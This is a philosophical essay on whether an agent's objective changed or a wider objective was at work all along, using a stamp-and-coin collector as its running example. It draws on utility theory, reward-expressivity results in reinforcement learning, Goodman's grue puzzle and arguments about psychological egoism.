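# Did the objective change, or was a wider objective at work all along?

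## What does it mean to say that an objective changed?

An objective is what an agent is trying to bring about, and the agent's choices make sense as attempts to do so. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a machine. Agents often begin to pursue something they did not pursue before. For example, a student drops law for music, a charity that fought one disease takes up another, or a game-playing program switches from one kind of target to another. We usually say that the agent's objective changed. But we could often say instead that the agent had a broader objective from the start, and that both the old and new conduct served it. Perhaps the student always wanted an audience, and music offered a better one than law.

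Suppose a collector buys only stamps for three years and only coins from the fourth year on, although dealers offer her both throughout. Her objective may have changed at the end of the third year, or a wider objective may have been at work all along, meaning a single objective that she pursued by buying stamps and then by buying coins. Her receipts fit both descriptions, but the descriptions disagree about what she wanted. If her objective changed, she wanted something different in year four than in year three, whereas under a wider objective she wanted the same thing in both years and changed only how she pursued it. The difference matters to a dealer deciding whether to offer her medals next year.

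### Wanting, preferring and professing

In *Preferences and the Explanation of Social Behavior*, the sociologist Freese (2008) lists sixteen words that social scientists use for what people are after, including "objectives". He settles on "preferences" because the word implies alternatives. We desire a thing in its own right, but we prefer it to something else, and we can prefer one thing to another while desiring neither. Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent chooses, favour the word for much the same reason. They often summarise an agent's preferences in a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In these terms, stating an agent's objective means saying which outcomes get the high numbers.

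The collector's case seems less dramatic if we think in terms of comparisons. She bought stamps when she could have bought coins, so presumably she preferred stamps, but she may still have valued coins. "Her objective changed" could mean that she began to value coins for the first time, or that she had always liked both and only their ranking changed.

Knowing that someone's preference between two things has reversed does not tell us her whole new ranking, as Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff show in their entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022). In their example, someone likes mustard A best, then B, then C, but grows tired of A and comes to like C better than A. Her new order might be C, A, B, or it might be C, B, A, and we can't tell which from knowing only that she now prefers C to A. The dealer has the same problem with stamps, medals and coins.

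Saying that someone has a preference can tell us more than what she chose. Freese gives the example of a person who chooses vanilla ice cream over chocolate. "She prefers vanilla" is informative because it excludes other explanations, such as that she prefers chocolate but the chocolate scoop had half melted. It also implies that she would have chosen chocolate if she had preferred it. Some theorists treat a preference as only a redescription of the choice, but Freese objects that the explanation then amounts to "I chose vanilla because I chose vanilla". Freese proposes instead that a preference concerns what the person would choose in a simple hypothetical case where nothing else interferes. When the actual choice differs, we look for the reason, such as the melted scoop.

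Scholars disagree about who can have preferences. Some philosophers hold that a preference is a state of mind, which people have and companies and machines lack. On this view, saying what a company wants is only a way of interpreting its behaviour. Functionalists identify a preference by its role in producing choices, so they can attribute preferences to companies and machines too. Freese sees no principled reason to think preferences belong more naturally to persons than to organisations. The definition of an objective given above leaves this dispute open, because it requires only that the agent's choices make sense as attempts to bring something about.

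A more practical difficulty is that nobody can observe another person's wants directly. As Freese points out, we often infer them from the very behaviour we hoped they would explain. Asking helps only so far, since people can be unsure what they want and do not always tell the truth about it. We therefore need to separate an agent's stated objective, the one it professes, from its operative objective, the one that governs its conduct. (Charles Perrow drew a similar distinction for organisations, between official and operative goals.) Suppose our collector tells her friends that she loves postal history but buys only what she expects to rise in price. If she starts telling them that she loves ancient Rome and still buys for resale value, her stated objective has changed but her operative one has not. The operative objective can also change while the stated one stays the same, as when someone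 keeps professing an old objective long after she has stopped acting on it. The claims at issue concern operative objectives, though what an agent professes may be evidence about them.

### Means, final ends and lottery tickets

We want some things only for what they lead to. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who believes that fluoride prevents tooth decay may prefer fluoride toothpaste, and may well drop that preference if they stop believing this. The toothpaste is a means to healthy teeth, which may themselves be a means to something else, such as eating without pain. Wherever the chain stops, there is a final end, something the person wants for its own sake.

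Your preferences can change while your final end stays the same. Suppose someone holds out two lottery tickets, one in each hand, and offers you whichever you choose. You know only that each has the same tiny chance of winning, so you don't care which you get. Then you learn that the ticket in the left hand is the winner, and you want it very much. Your preference between the tickets changed because you learned which one would bring the prize, but you wanted the prize all along.

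Decision theorists can say exactly where the change happened. In the standard account, the expected utility of an option *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where *s* runs over the possible states of the world, P(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to each state, and U(*a*, *s*) is how much she values the result of choosing *a* in that state. Let winning the prize count as 1 and not winning it as 0, and let each ticket start with one chance in a million. Both options then have an expected utility of 0.000001. After the news, the left ticket has an expected utility of 1 and the right ticket 0. The probabilities moved, and U is the same function it was before.

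The preference for the left ticket is a derived preference because it depends on a preference for winning over losing and a belief that the left ticket wins. A fundamental preference does not depend on other preferences. A rough test is to keep asking someone why she wants something. She wants the left ticket because it wins, and she wants to win because she would like the money. She may have reasons for wanting the money too, but eventually she will probably say that she just likes one thing more than another. People differ in where they stop. One collector buys coins as savings, another buys them because she likes coins, and a third buys them for both reasons, so she would still like them if the price collapsed.

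Many apparent changes of objective are lottery cases, in which a preference changes because a belief did, and nobody disputes them. A commuter who takes a new route after hearing about roadworks still wants to get to work. The belief doesn't have to be about means. In the encyclopedia's example, the prize is a trip to Florida, and how much you want to win it depends on the weather you expect there, although winning doesn't affect the weather. If our collector bought stamps purely as an investment, and read at the end of year three that stamp prices were about to fall, her switch to coins is also a lottery case.

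Suppose there is no such belief, and she learned nothing about prices, stamps or coins. Then either a fundamental preference changed or a deeper preference, not yet identified, stayed the same. Theorists have tended to build the second possibility into their models. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues observe that most models of rational action assume preferences change only when beliefs do, and they propose a model that relaxes this assumption. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went furthest in the other direction, setting out to explain apparent changes of taste by tastes that never change.

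New information can also change a fundamental preference, which makes the sorting harder. An outgoing man might learn from a letter that someone he loved has died, and afterwards no longer care for company. The news caused the change, but he didn't learn that parties were a poor way of getting something else he wanted. In the lottery case, by contrast, you only learned which ticket to take. So knowing that an agent learned something just before its conduct changed isn't enough. One also has to ask whether the new belief, combined with a preference the agent already had, gives a reason for the new conduct.

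### Three ways to widen an objective

Computer scientists ran into a version of the collector's problem when they tried to define what it means for a planning program to have a goal. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) say that something is a goal for an agent if the agent likes outcomes that include it at least as well as outcomes that lack it but are otherwise the same. One of their examples is a person who likes to wear a raincoat when she is out in the rain and likes to go without one when she is not. If we describe the outcomes in the obvious way, by whether she is out in the rain and whether she has the coat on, then neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one counts as a goal, because which she prefers depends on whether she is out in the rain.

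Wellman and Doyle suggest several repairs. One is to name a deeper goal that the raincoat serves, "I am dry". Another is to make the goal conditional, so that wearing a raincoat is a goal only among the outcomes where she is out in the rain. A third is to build the qualification into the goal itself, which becomes "either I am not out in the rain or I am wearing a raincoat". Nobody would say that this woman's objective changes whenever she steps indoors. But if her goal depended on the date instead of the weather, she would look a good deal like the collector, who preferred stamps before a certain date and coins after it. The two descriptions differ on whether the fourth year is to the collector what stepping indoors is to the woman.

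The collector's wider objective can take at least three forms. A *general objective* is a common end that the old aim and the new aim both serve. Stamps and coins are both small things that governments issue, usually with a portrait or an emblem, so perhaps she wanted all along to own a record of how states present themselves. This is the collector's version of "I am dry". To explain why she bought stamps first and coins later, we also need to know something about her beliefs or circumstances, for instance that by the end of year three she thought she had found every stamp worth having. Her turn to coins is then a derived change like the one in the lottery.

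A *conditional objective* has the form "the first aim until a certain time or event, the second aim after it". Hers would be to collect stamps until the end of the third year and coins from then on. Stamps and coins need not have anything in common, and the only thing she has to learn is the date. Such objectives are ordinary. People plan to save until they are sixty and spend afterwards, and when they start spending at sixty, we say they kept to the plan.

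The *lookup objective* is the strangest of the three. It simply gives top marks to whatever the agent in fact did. Let *h* stand for any possible record of purchases. The collector's lookup objective is then

U(*h*) = 1 if *h* is the record of what she actually bought, and U(*h*) = 0 for every other record.

She did as well by this standard as anyone could. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the general recipe. Whatever history of behaviour we observe, the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. The name comes from the lookup table, a list in which one finds an answer instead of working it out.

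The three objectives differ in what they imply about an offer she never received. Suppose that in year two a dealer had shown her a beautiful coin at a very low price. Under the general objective, she had a reason to buy it, unless some belief or circumstance gave her a reason to avoid coins at the time. Under the conditional objective, she had no reason to buy it, because coins did not count until year four. Under the lookup objective, she should have refused the coin and, just as firmly, any beautiful, cheap stamp that she did not actually buy.

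### Fitting an objective to the record

To *rationalise* a set of choices is to show that an agent with a given objective would have made them. The conditional and lookup objectives rationalise the collector's purchases on their own, and the general objective does so if we also attribute a certain belief to her. The claim that she wanted stamps for three years and then wanted coins rationalises them too. An observer who has all her receipts in year five can write out any of these explanations.

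Writing them out after seeing the receipts is *post-hoc attribution*, which means crediting an agent with an objective, or a change of objective, chosen to fit behaviour already observed. The result may still be true. Doctors diagnose after the symptoms appear, and are often right. But an observer who already has the receipts can make almost any story fit them, so the fit alone is poor evidence for the story. Stronger evidence would come from an *independent specification* of the objective, one that states it on grounds other than the behaviour it is meant to explain, or before that behaviour is seen. An example would be a letter from her first year that read "stamps for three years, and then I shall turn to coins".

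A claim is *vacuous* if it is compatible with every possible observation, in which case no observation supports it either. This is a different fault from being post-hoc. An observer might think of "she wants objects that governments issue" only in year five, but a sixth year spent buying seashells would still count against it. It is hard to see what could count against "there is some objective or other that she was pursuing all along" if a suitable objective can be found for seashells and for anything else she might have bought. If an observer can announce a change of objective whenever her purchases change, the claim that her objective changed may be vacuous too, since seashells would not count against it either.

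The question about the collector therefore has two parts. The first is whether a wider objective can always be found, for any agent and any conduct before and after the apparent change, and whether that holds for general and conditional objectives or only for lookup objectives. The second is what follows if one can always be found. Either no evidence could refute the claim that "her objective changed", or some wider objectives are so much worse as explanations that their mere possibility doesn't undermine the claim.

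## Can a wider objective always be constructed?

An observer can construct a lookup objective for any agent and any conduct. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, gave a two-line proof in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Some writers had argued that a very intelligent machine would have to act as if it maximised expected utility, and would therefore pursue some goal single-mindedly. Shah answered that any conduct can be described as maximising expected utility, so we can't use that description to tell which machines have goals.

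Call a complete rule for acting a *policy*. Given any history, meaning everything that has happened so far, a policy yields the next action. Let π be the agent's policy, *h* a history and *a* an action, and define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if π takes action *a* after history *h*, and U(*h*, *a*) = 0 otherwise.

The agent's total is the sum of these marks over all its choices. A policy can earn at most 1 at each choice, and π earns 1 at every choice, so no policy has a higher total.

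The collector's lookup objective, as written earlier, gave its mark to one whole record of purchases. Shah's version marks each choice separately and also covers histories that never happened, such as one where a dealer offers her a beautiful, cheap coin in year two. If she would have bought the coin, buying it gets a 1. An observer who has only her receipts doesn't know what she would have done, so he can write down a different U for each way of filling in the choices she never faced.

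The proof assumes that every policy makes the same number of choices. Suppose that the collector's policy, π, bankrupts her after six purchases, and that refusing the fifth would have let her make twenty choices in all. π earns six marks, while a policy that refuses the fifth purchase and otherwise follows π loses one mark but earns nineteen. We can fix this by giving 0 to every choice made after a departure from π. The second policy then keeps only the four marks it earned before the refusal, and π is best again.

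One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. It maximises a utility function U that assigns the highest value to exactly those twitches. If it breaks down tomorrow, it will have maximised a U that assigns the highest value to breaking down tomorrow. We learn nothing about the robot from this, because we have to know what it does before we can write U down.

### Joining two aims at a date

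A conditional objective has more to it than a list of marks, since it names two aims and a time to switch. Let *x*ₜ be what the collector buys in year *t*, let S(*x*ₜ) be the number of stamps in it and C(*x*ₜ) the number of coins. If the switch comes at the end of year *k*, her total is

W = Σ S(*x*ₜ) for *t* ≤ *k*, plus Σ C(*x*ₜ) for *t* > *k*.

For our collector, *k* is 3. If nothing she did in the first three years affected what she could buy later, she would maximise W by buying all the stamps she could before the switch and all the coins she could after it. But she can save money, so buying this way may not maximise W.

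Suppose she has £100 a year for six years, a stamp costs £10 and a coin costs £5. If she wanted only stamps for the first three years and then, to her own surprise, only coins, she would have bought 30 stamps and then 60 coins, and W would be 90. If W had been her objective from the start, she would have saved £300 over the first three years and then spent £600 on 120 coins, for a W of 120. So W does not rationalise her receipts, even though it combines the two aims she seems to have had.

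The observer can fix this by counting each stamp as *w* points. Her actual purchases then score 30*w* + 60 and the saving plan still scores 120, so her purchases win whenever *w* is more than 2. The same method works in general. Suppose that any plan that would leave her better placed after the switch loses her at least *d* points before it, and that the most she could gain afterwards is *M* points. Then any *w* greater than *M*/*d* makes the early loss outweigh the later gain. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) uses this method for any agent that acts over several steps. If we can choose the rewards at every step, we can make the early ones large enough to outweigh any later ones, so any policy is optimal for some choice of rewards.

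But the weight also affects the collector's choices. With *w* at 3, she would rather have one stamp in year two than two coins in year four, even if she knew that she was going to turn to coins. She has a plan but makes no preparations for its second half, unlike people who save until sixty so that they can spend afterwards. So an observer who had expected an ordinary plan, with stamps and coins counting equally, would find evidence against it in her receipts.

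Whether a wider objective fits the record also depends on how many switches the observer allows. If he allows only one switch between buying stamps and buying coins, the objective can't fit a record of stamps, coins, stamps and coins again. With three switches it can. He can fit any record by adding a new clause for every purchase, but the result is a lookup objective.

### When no common end turns up

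General objectives are harder to find. Suppose the observer proposes that the collector wanted "small antiques that hold their value", but the coins she bought in year four turn out to be modern replicas that no dealer would take back. He can keep the proposal if she believed they were genuine, but not if she knew they were replicas. He could then propose "portraits of rulers", which fails if the replicas show ships.

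He may never succeed. Suppose that the common end gives a stamp the value V(stamp) and a coin the value V(coin), that these values depend on nothing else, and that stamps and coins were always available at the same price. She took a stamp in year three, so V(stamp) can't be lower than V(coin). She took a coin in year four, so V(coin) can't be lower than V(stamp). The two values must be equal. But an agent who valued stamps and coins equally could have bought them in any order, so this end is compatible with her record but doesn't explain it. Nor does "stamps or coins, she didn't mind which" explain it.

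The observer has two options. He can propose an objective like "things that she found interesting", but if his only evidence that a thing interested her is that she bought it, he has restated the lookup objective in ordinary words. Or he can let the value of a coin depend on more than its being a coin, such as what she already owned or believed. A coin may well have appealed to her more after three years of stamps, as bread appeals less after the third slice. This is a good explanation, but it requires him to include her past in the description of what she was choosing.

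### What a restriction rules out

So far the observer has been free to let an objective depend on anything. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, have worked out what happens when that freedom is limited. Many accept some form of the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a reward. They usually also require the reward to be *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the agent's present state and action.

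Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found simple tasks that no such reward can express. In their main example an agent has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose that our collector visits a dealer in the north one week and a dealer in the south the next, and that both sell stamps and coins. She wants to buy stamps from one and coins from the other, and doesn't mind which way round. Write R(N, s) for the reward for buying stamps in the north, and so on. The two plans she likes score

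R(N, s) + R(S, c) and R(N, c) + R(S, s),

and the two she dislikes, which are to buy the same thing from both, score

R(N, s) + R(S, s) and R(N, c) + R(S, c).

The first pair and the second pair have equal sums because both contain the same four rewards. So the two plans she likes can't both score higher than the two she dislikes, whatever numbers we choose. Abel and colleagues show that this result does not depend on how the agent moves between the states or how heavily it discounts later rewards. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid has to keep moving in one direction, which can be any of the four.

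Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that expressed them, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. For objectives of this restricted kind, they also found an efficient procedure that returns a suitable reward when one exists and reports failure when none does.

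Another of their results is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This resembles the observer's trouble with antiques and replicas. Similarly, finding one objective for the stamp years and another for the coin years does not provide one that works for both.

These theorems exclude less than they may seem to. As Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, any single policy that always does the same thing in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. (Shah's construction works here too, with states in place of histories.) If the collector's receipts show stamps from the north and coins from the south, some Markov reward fits them. To rule out every such reward, the observer would also have to know that the collector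 would have been just as happy with coins from the north and stamps from the south, and less happy with stamps from both. The observer can't learn this from the purchases alone.

The switch from stamps to coins is different because the collector may have made different choices in the same state. Suppose that the state consists only of what is on sale, and that her purchases don't affect it. Skalse and Abate note that for any Markov reward, at least one optimal policy always responds to a given state in the same way. Her policy doesn't, so it can't be the only optimal one. If it is optimal at all, stamps and coins must be worth the same to her, which is the indifference that explained nothing before. But the observer can describe the same collector's situation with the date included in the state, so that "both on sale in year three" and "both on sale in year four" are two states. A reward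 can then favour stamps in one and coins in the other, which makes the conditional objective an ordinary Markov reward.

An observer can also loosen the restriction by allowing several rewards instead of one. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), Miura proves that any collection of deterministic policies can be picked out by some set of rewards. The collector with two dealers is a simple case. If one reward scores stamps, another scores coins, and a plan must yield at least one of each every fortnight, the two plans she likes pass and the two she dislikes fail.

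But a single reward can't do everything that several can. Suppose the collector puts stamps first and uses coins only to break ties, so that the slightest gain in stamps outranks any number of coins. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no single Markov reward reproduces this collector's whole ranking of policies. The finite weight *w* was enough to make one policy the best, but it can't put every policy in the right order, because if some policies leave purchases to chance, the gain in stamps can be so small that coins outweigh it.

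### Which preferences a reward can represent

We can ask what an agent's preferences must be like for a reward to represent them, instead of looking for tasks that a reward can't express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) takes an agent's goals to be its preferences among histories and among lotteries over histories, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. It starts from the four axioms on which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded modern utility theory.

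*Completeness* requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. *Independence* requires that mixing the same third lottery into both A and B, in the same proportion, does not change the agent's preference between them. *Continuity* requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, it is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C. The agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does.

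Bowling and colleagues show that these four are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. We just let the reward for each new experience be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which they call Temporal γ-Indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same experience *t* in front of both. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

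u(*t* then A) − u(*t* then B) = γ(*t*) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(*t*) is a number between 0 and 1. An earlier experience may shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse it.

The collector with two dealers breaks this axiom. If she bought stamps in the north, she would rather buy coins in the south, and if she bought coins in the north, she would rather buy stamps. Her first purchase reverses her preference between the same two futures, and no γ between 0 and 1 can produce that reversal. Bowling and colleagues observe that enlarging the state, for instance to record her last purchase, can resolve the difficulty.

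The conditional objective also breaks the axiom if her experiences are undated. Suppose she buys one thing a year and has two possible futures, one starting with a stamp and the other with a coin. If nothing comes before them, the stamp is better, because it falls in year one. If three years of purchases come before both, the coin is better, because it falls in year four. If the experiences are dated, the objective no longer breaks the axiom, because "a coin in year four" is the same item wherever it appears in the comparison.

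*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares goals to language. Two sentences can differ in form but have the same meaning, and a meaning can be easier to express in one language than in another. On this view, a reward function is like a sentence whose meaning is a ranking of ways to behave, so we can ask which rankings a given language of goals can express. We therefore need to specify the language before we can say whether a wider objective can always be constructed.

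### Raffles

The axioms would exclude very little if the collector never had to choose under uncertainty. Shah makes this point about a world without chance, in which each action leads to one known history. Three of the four axioms then rule out almost nothing, and the fourth requires only that the collector's ranking of histories be transitive. She lives through only one history, so the observer can rank that one highest.

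Lotteries make a difference because the same outcome can turn up in many of them. Let the possible prizes be a stamp, a coin and nothing. When the collector may simply have one or the other, she takes the stamp. Then someone offers her a choice of two raffle tickets. One has an even chance of winning a stamp, the other has an even chance of winning a coin, and both win nothing otherwise. She takes the ticket for the coin. For that to maximise expected utility we need

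½U(coin) + ½U(nothing) ≥ ½U(stamp) + ½U(nothing),

and so U(coin) ≥ U(stamp). Unless she was indifferent, her first choice required the opposite. No utility function on these three prizes fits both choices. With the prizes fixed, three numbers have to account for everything she does across an unlimited number of possible raffles, and it's easy for her to do something that they can't account for.

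The observer could reply that a coin won in a raffle and a coin picked off a tray are different outcomes. This gives him more numbers to choose, which removes the conflict. The philosopher John Broome has asked what could justify such a distinction. If the observer may count the whole situation as part of the outcome, including the other options on offer, no outcome appears in more than one choice. So the raffles help only if he fixes the list of outcomes before he sees what she chooses.

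An agent can break an axiom and still have a clear objective. Bowling and colleagues describe objectives that ask for as much of one thing as possible while the average of something else stays above a floor. For example, a charity wants to treat as many patients as it can, provided that it doesn't run a deficit on average. Plan A treats 100 patients and breaks even. Plan B treats 300 and loses £1 million, so the charity prefers A. Plan C treats nobody and saves £1 million. Now suppose the charity tosses a coin and follows plan C if it lands tails. If heads means plan A, it expects to treat 50 patients and save £500,000. If heads means plan B, it expects to treat 150 and break even. Both gambles meet the budget rule, so the charity prefers the one with B, which treats more people. Its preference between A and B has reversed, which Independence forbids, but its objective hasn't changed.

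Completeness can also fail for a good reason. Someone may be unable to rank a just verdict against a merciful one, yet not be indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals without such incomparability. So even if some utility function fits such a person's conduct, it attributes to them a comparison they never made.

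### How much detail to allow

One natural restriction is to let the objective value only the state in which an agent ends up. Wentworth and Lorell apply this restriction to an agent that acts over several steps in a world without chance, and show that some policies then fit no objective except total indifference. Their example is an agent that can move from any state to any other at each step but always stays where it is. If it starts in state X, it stays there although it could have reached Y, so X must be at least as good as Y. By the same reasoning, Y must be at least as good as X, because the agent also stays in Y if it starts there. This holds for every pair of states, so all of them must be equally good. A collector who would never exchange her collection for another, whichever one she had, would be an agent of this kind if she cared only about what she owned at the end.

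Wentworth and Lorell offer the theorem as a reply to the complaint that every system maximises some utility function. In their view, the claim that an agent maximises utility was always meant to be about utility "over some specific stuff", and it can be false once the stuff is specified. That seems right as far as it goes, but somebody still has to specify the stuff, and a choice that looks sensible can imply that sensible people aren't maximising utility. Suppose someone pays to fly to Lisbon on a Friday and pays again to fly home on the Sunday. If only the final location and bank balance count, they have paid twice to end up where they began. They wanted a short trip, an ordinary conditional objective that we can't state without mentioning the days in between.

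All of this assumes that the agent is good at pursuing its objective. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have shown that even more objectives fit the agent's behavior if an observer allows that it may plan badly.

Whether a wider objective can always be constructed therefore depends on how finely the observer may describe outcomes and histories. If he may mention only whether the collector bought a stamp or a coin, no fixed objective explains why she changed from one to the other. If he may also mention the date, a conditional objective explains the change, although he may have to give the early years extra weight. If he may mention everything that happened before each purchase, some objective fits her conduct, and some objective would also have fitted if she had bought seashells. A general objective is less certain at any level of detail, because it has to name an end that the stamps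 and the coins actually served, and there may not have been one.

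## Does the possibility of redescription make claims of change empty?

Since wider objectives are so easy to construct, a sceptic about change could argue as follows.

1. For every apparent change of objective, some wider objective fits the agent's conduct both before and after it.
2. If some wider objective always fits, no observation favours the claim that the objective changed over the claim that a wider one was at work all along.
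3. A claim that no observation favours over its rival is vacuous.
4. So the claim that an agent's objective changed is vacuous.

Premise 1 is true of lookup objectives and of conditional objectives with enough clauses, but not always of general objectives. So the sceptic has to rely on the first two kinds of wider objective, which anyone can write down for any record, and this makes premise 2 harder to defend.

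The sceptic has a different wider objective for each possible record. Suppose the collector buys either stamps or coins in each of six years, which allows 2⁶ = 64 possible records, and she in fact buys stamps for the first three years and coins for the last three. The lookup objective for that record fits it perfectly, but if she had bought coins in year two, the sceptic would have proposed another of the 64, and it would have fitted just as well. Before he saw the receipts, he had no reason to prefer any one of them. If he spreads his confidence evenly, the view that she was pursuing some lookup objective gives her actual record a probability of 1/64. The view that she began with stamps and switched to coins once, at the end of one of the first five years, allows only five records. If each of those years is equally likely, this view gives her actual record a probability of 1/5, nearly thirteen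 times as high.

So an observation can favour a change over a rival built from that same observation, whether or not predicting data generally counts for more than accommodating them. The arithmetic doesn't favour a change over every rival, though. A conditional objective of the form "stamps up to some year, coins after it" also allows only five records, and her receipts can't distinguish it from a change. Other evidence can, because a collector who planned from the start to turn to coins, and who cared about them as much as about stamps, would have saved money for them. Premise 2 is about all observations, not just receipts.

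Even if we found two accounts that no observation could separate, Premise 3 would still be wrong, because a claim can be indistinguishable from one rival without being compatible with every possible observation. If Anna or her identical twin took money from a drawer and nobody can find out which, "Anna took it" is still not vacuous, because it would be false if the money were in the drawer. Likewise, "she wanted stamps until the end of year three and has wanted coins since" leads us to expect coins in year five, and a year of stamps would count against it.

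The sceptic's argument also applies to the claim that a wider objective was at work all along. For any wider objective, an observer can write down a history of changes that fits the same conduct. If that were enough to stop any observation from favouring the wider objective, this claim would be empty too. So someone who accepts the argument can't conclude that the collector's objective stayed the same. He can only conclude that there was no question to ask, and he would have to say this even about people who save until sixty and then spend, as they always said they would.

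### Green, grue and stoins

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar difficulty about colours in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. For some future time *t*, an object is *grue* if someone observes it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. Our evidence that all emeralds are green therefore seems equally good evidence that all emeralds are grue, yet the two generalisations conflict about emeralds first examined after *t*.

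The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" does not show that it is a trick word, because whether a definition needs a time depends on which words we start with. Suppose we add *bleen*, for blue objects observed before *t* and green objects not observed before *t*. A person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a time to define our word "green", as "observed before *t* and grue, or not observed before *t* and bleen".

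Simpler definitions of "grue" and "bleen" cover changes in a single thing. A thing is grue before *t* if it is green at that moment, and grue from *t* onwards if it is blue at that moment. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. A door repainted from green to blue at *t* stays grue, while a door that stays green changes from grue to bleen. Whether a door changed colour therefore depends on which words we accept as colour words.

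We can redescribe the collector's purchases in the same way. A *stoin* is a stamp bought in the first three years or a coin bought later. A *coimp* is a coin bought in the first three years or a stamp bought later. She has bought nothing but stoins for six years. Her brother, who bought stamps in all six years, switched from stoins to coimps at the end of year three. Redescription can just as easily turn constancy into change, so a sceptic who thinks that "stoin" shows that she never changed has the same reason to think that her brother did.

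Goodman's solution was to prefer the predicates that people have relied on most in past predictions, which include "green" but not "grue". This favours "stamp" over "stoin", but it is a fact about our habits, and we would like one about the collector. One such fact is what she would choose if her calendar were wrong, which separates the two descriptions even though both fit her receipts. Suppose that her calendar is a month slow when year three ends. If she wants stoins, she will go on choosing stamps for another month, because she has to know the date to tell a stoin from a coimp. If she has simply lost her taste for stamps, she will choose coins whatever date the calendar shows.

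### When every motive counts as selfish

Some people think everyone shares a single wider objective. *Psychological Egoism* (Feinberg, 1978) defines psychological egoism as the view that the only thing anyone can ultimately pursue is their own self-interest. If this view is true, a banker who leaves her job to nurse the sick still has the same ultimate objective and has only changed how she pursues it.

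One argument for egoism is that whenever I act, I act on my own motives, and so I am always after something for myself. Feinberg replies that the first half is a tautology and the second half does not follow from it. A motive is selfish because of its aim, and we can't learn its aim from the fact that it is mine. Another argument is that people feel pleasure when they get what they want, so pleasure must be what they wanted. Feinberg answers with William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

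The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler went further and argued that such pleasure is evidence against egoism, because we wouldn't get it unless we already wanted something else. Feinberg illustrates this with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who is supposed to have stopped a coach to save some piglets from drowning. Lincoln reportedly called this the essence of selfishness, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. But if he had cared nothing for the pigs, leaving them to drown would not have disturbed him. Butler, who regretted that people weren't more selfish, also noticed that malice is no more selfish than kindness, because people ruin themselves to hurt their enemies.

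An egoist can escape all this by defining self-interest as the satisfaction of whatever preferences a person has. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, egoism is then trivially true of anything people do intentionally. Suppose one soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, and another pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. Both do what they most want, so on this definition they are equally selfish. Feinberg adds that a desire for nothing but satisfaction has no content. If my only desire is to satisfy my desires, we can keep asking "satisfaction of what?" forever.

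Hauptli's *Supplement* (2013) summarises the test at the end of Feinberg's essay. A person who can't conceive of any experience that would count against a general statement is not putting forward an empirical hypothesis. An egoist in this position has in effect redefined "selfish" as "motivated". We would then need new words to distinguish "selfish" acts that aim at other people's good from those that aim at one's own, which would bring back the old distinction.

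The wider objective "She always wanted to satisfy her desires" has the same defect. It covers the stamps and the coins, but it would also cover seashells. To explain why the collector bought stamps in year two and coins in year five, we have to add that she desired stamps first and coins later, and that is the change the wider objective was meant to replace.

Feinberg also argued that "selfish" gets its meaning from the contrast with "unselfish", so not every act could be selfish. Hauptli doubts this and cites J. L. Mackie's remark that everything might be red, though we would then not notice redness or have a word for it. Mackie seems to be right. An egoist may claim that nobody has ever acted unselfishly, and a sceptic may claim that nobody's ultimate objective has ever changed. Both claims are bold and may be true, provided their defenders can describe a case that would refute them.

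### Maximising utility as a universal aim

Some economists and philosophers explain all human action as an attempt to maximise utility. In the chapter "The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality: Informal Interpretations" of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper argues that such a theory is either vacuous or inconsistent. It is vacuous if every action confirms it. Theorists sometimes try to give it content by appealing to unconscious desires to explain why people act against their own happiness. But nothing firmly limits when they may appeal to such a desire or what it must be, so, as Piper observes, they can always find one that fits.

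Suppose instead that the theory has content. Then someone could fail to maximise utility, so maximising it must be one of the ends people pursue. Because the theory is universal, this end must always come first, and people must sacrifice any other end that conflicts with it. But a person who maximises utility ranks each end by how much of her other ends she would have to sacrifice for it. To rank maximising utility first, she would have to weigh it against giving it up, which the theory rules out. Piper concludes that this end both has and cannot have a place in her ranking. The inconsistency disappears if we limit the theory's scope, and Piper accepts that it may work well for investments, lottery tickets and insurance.

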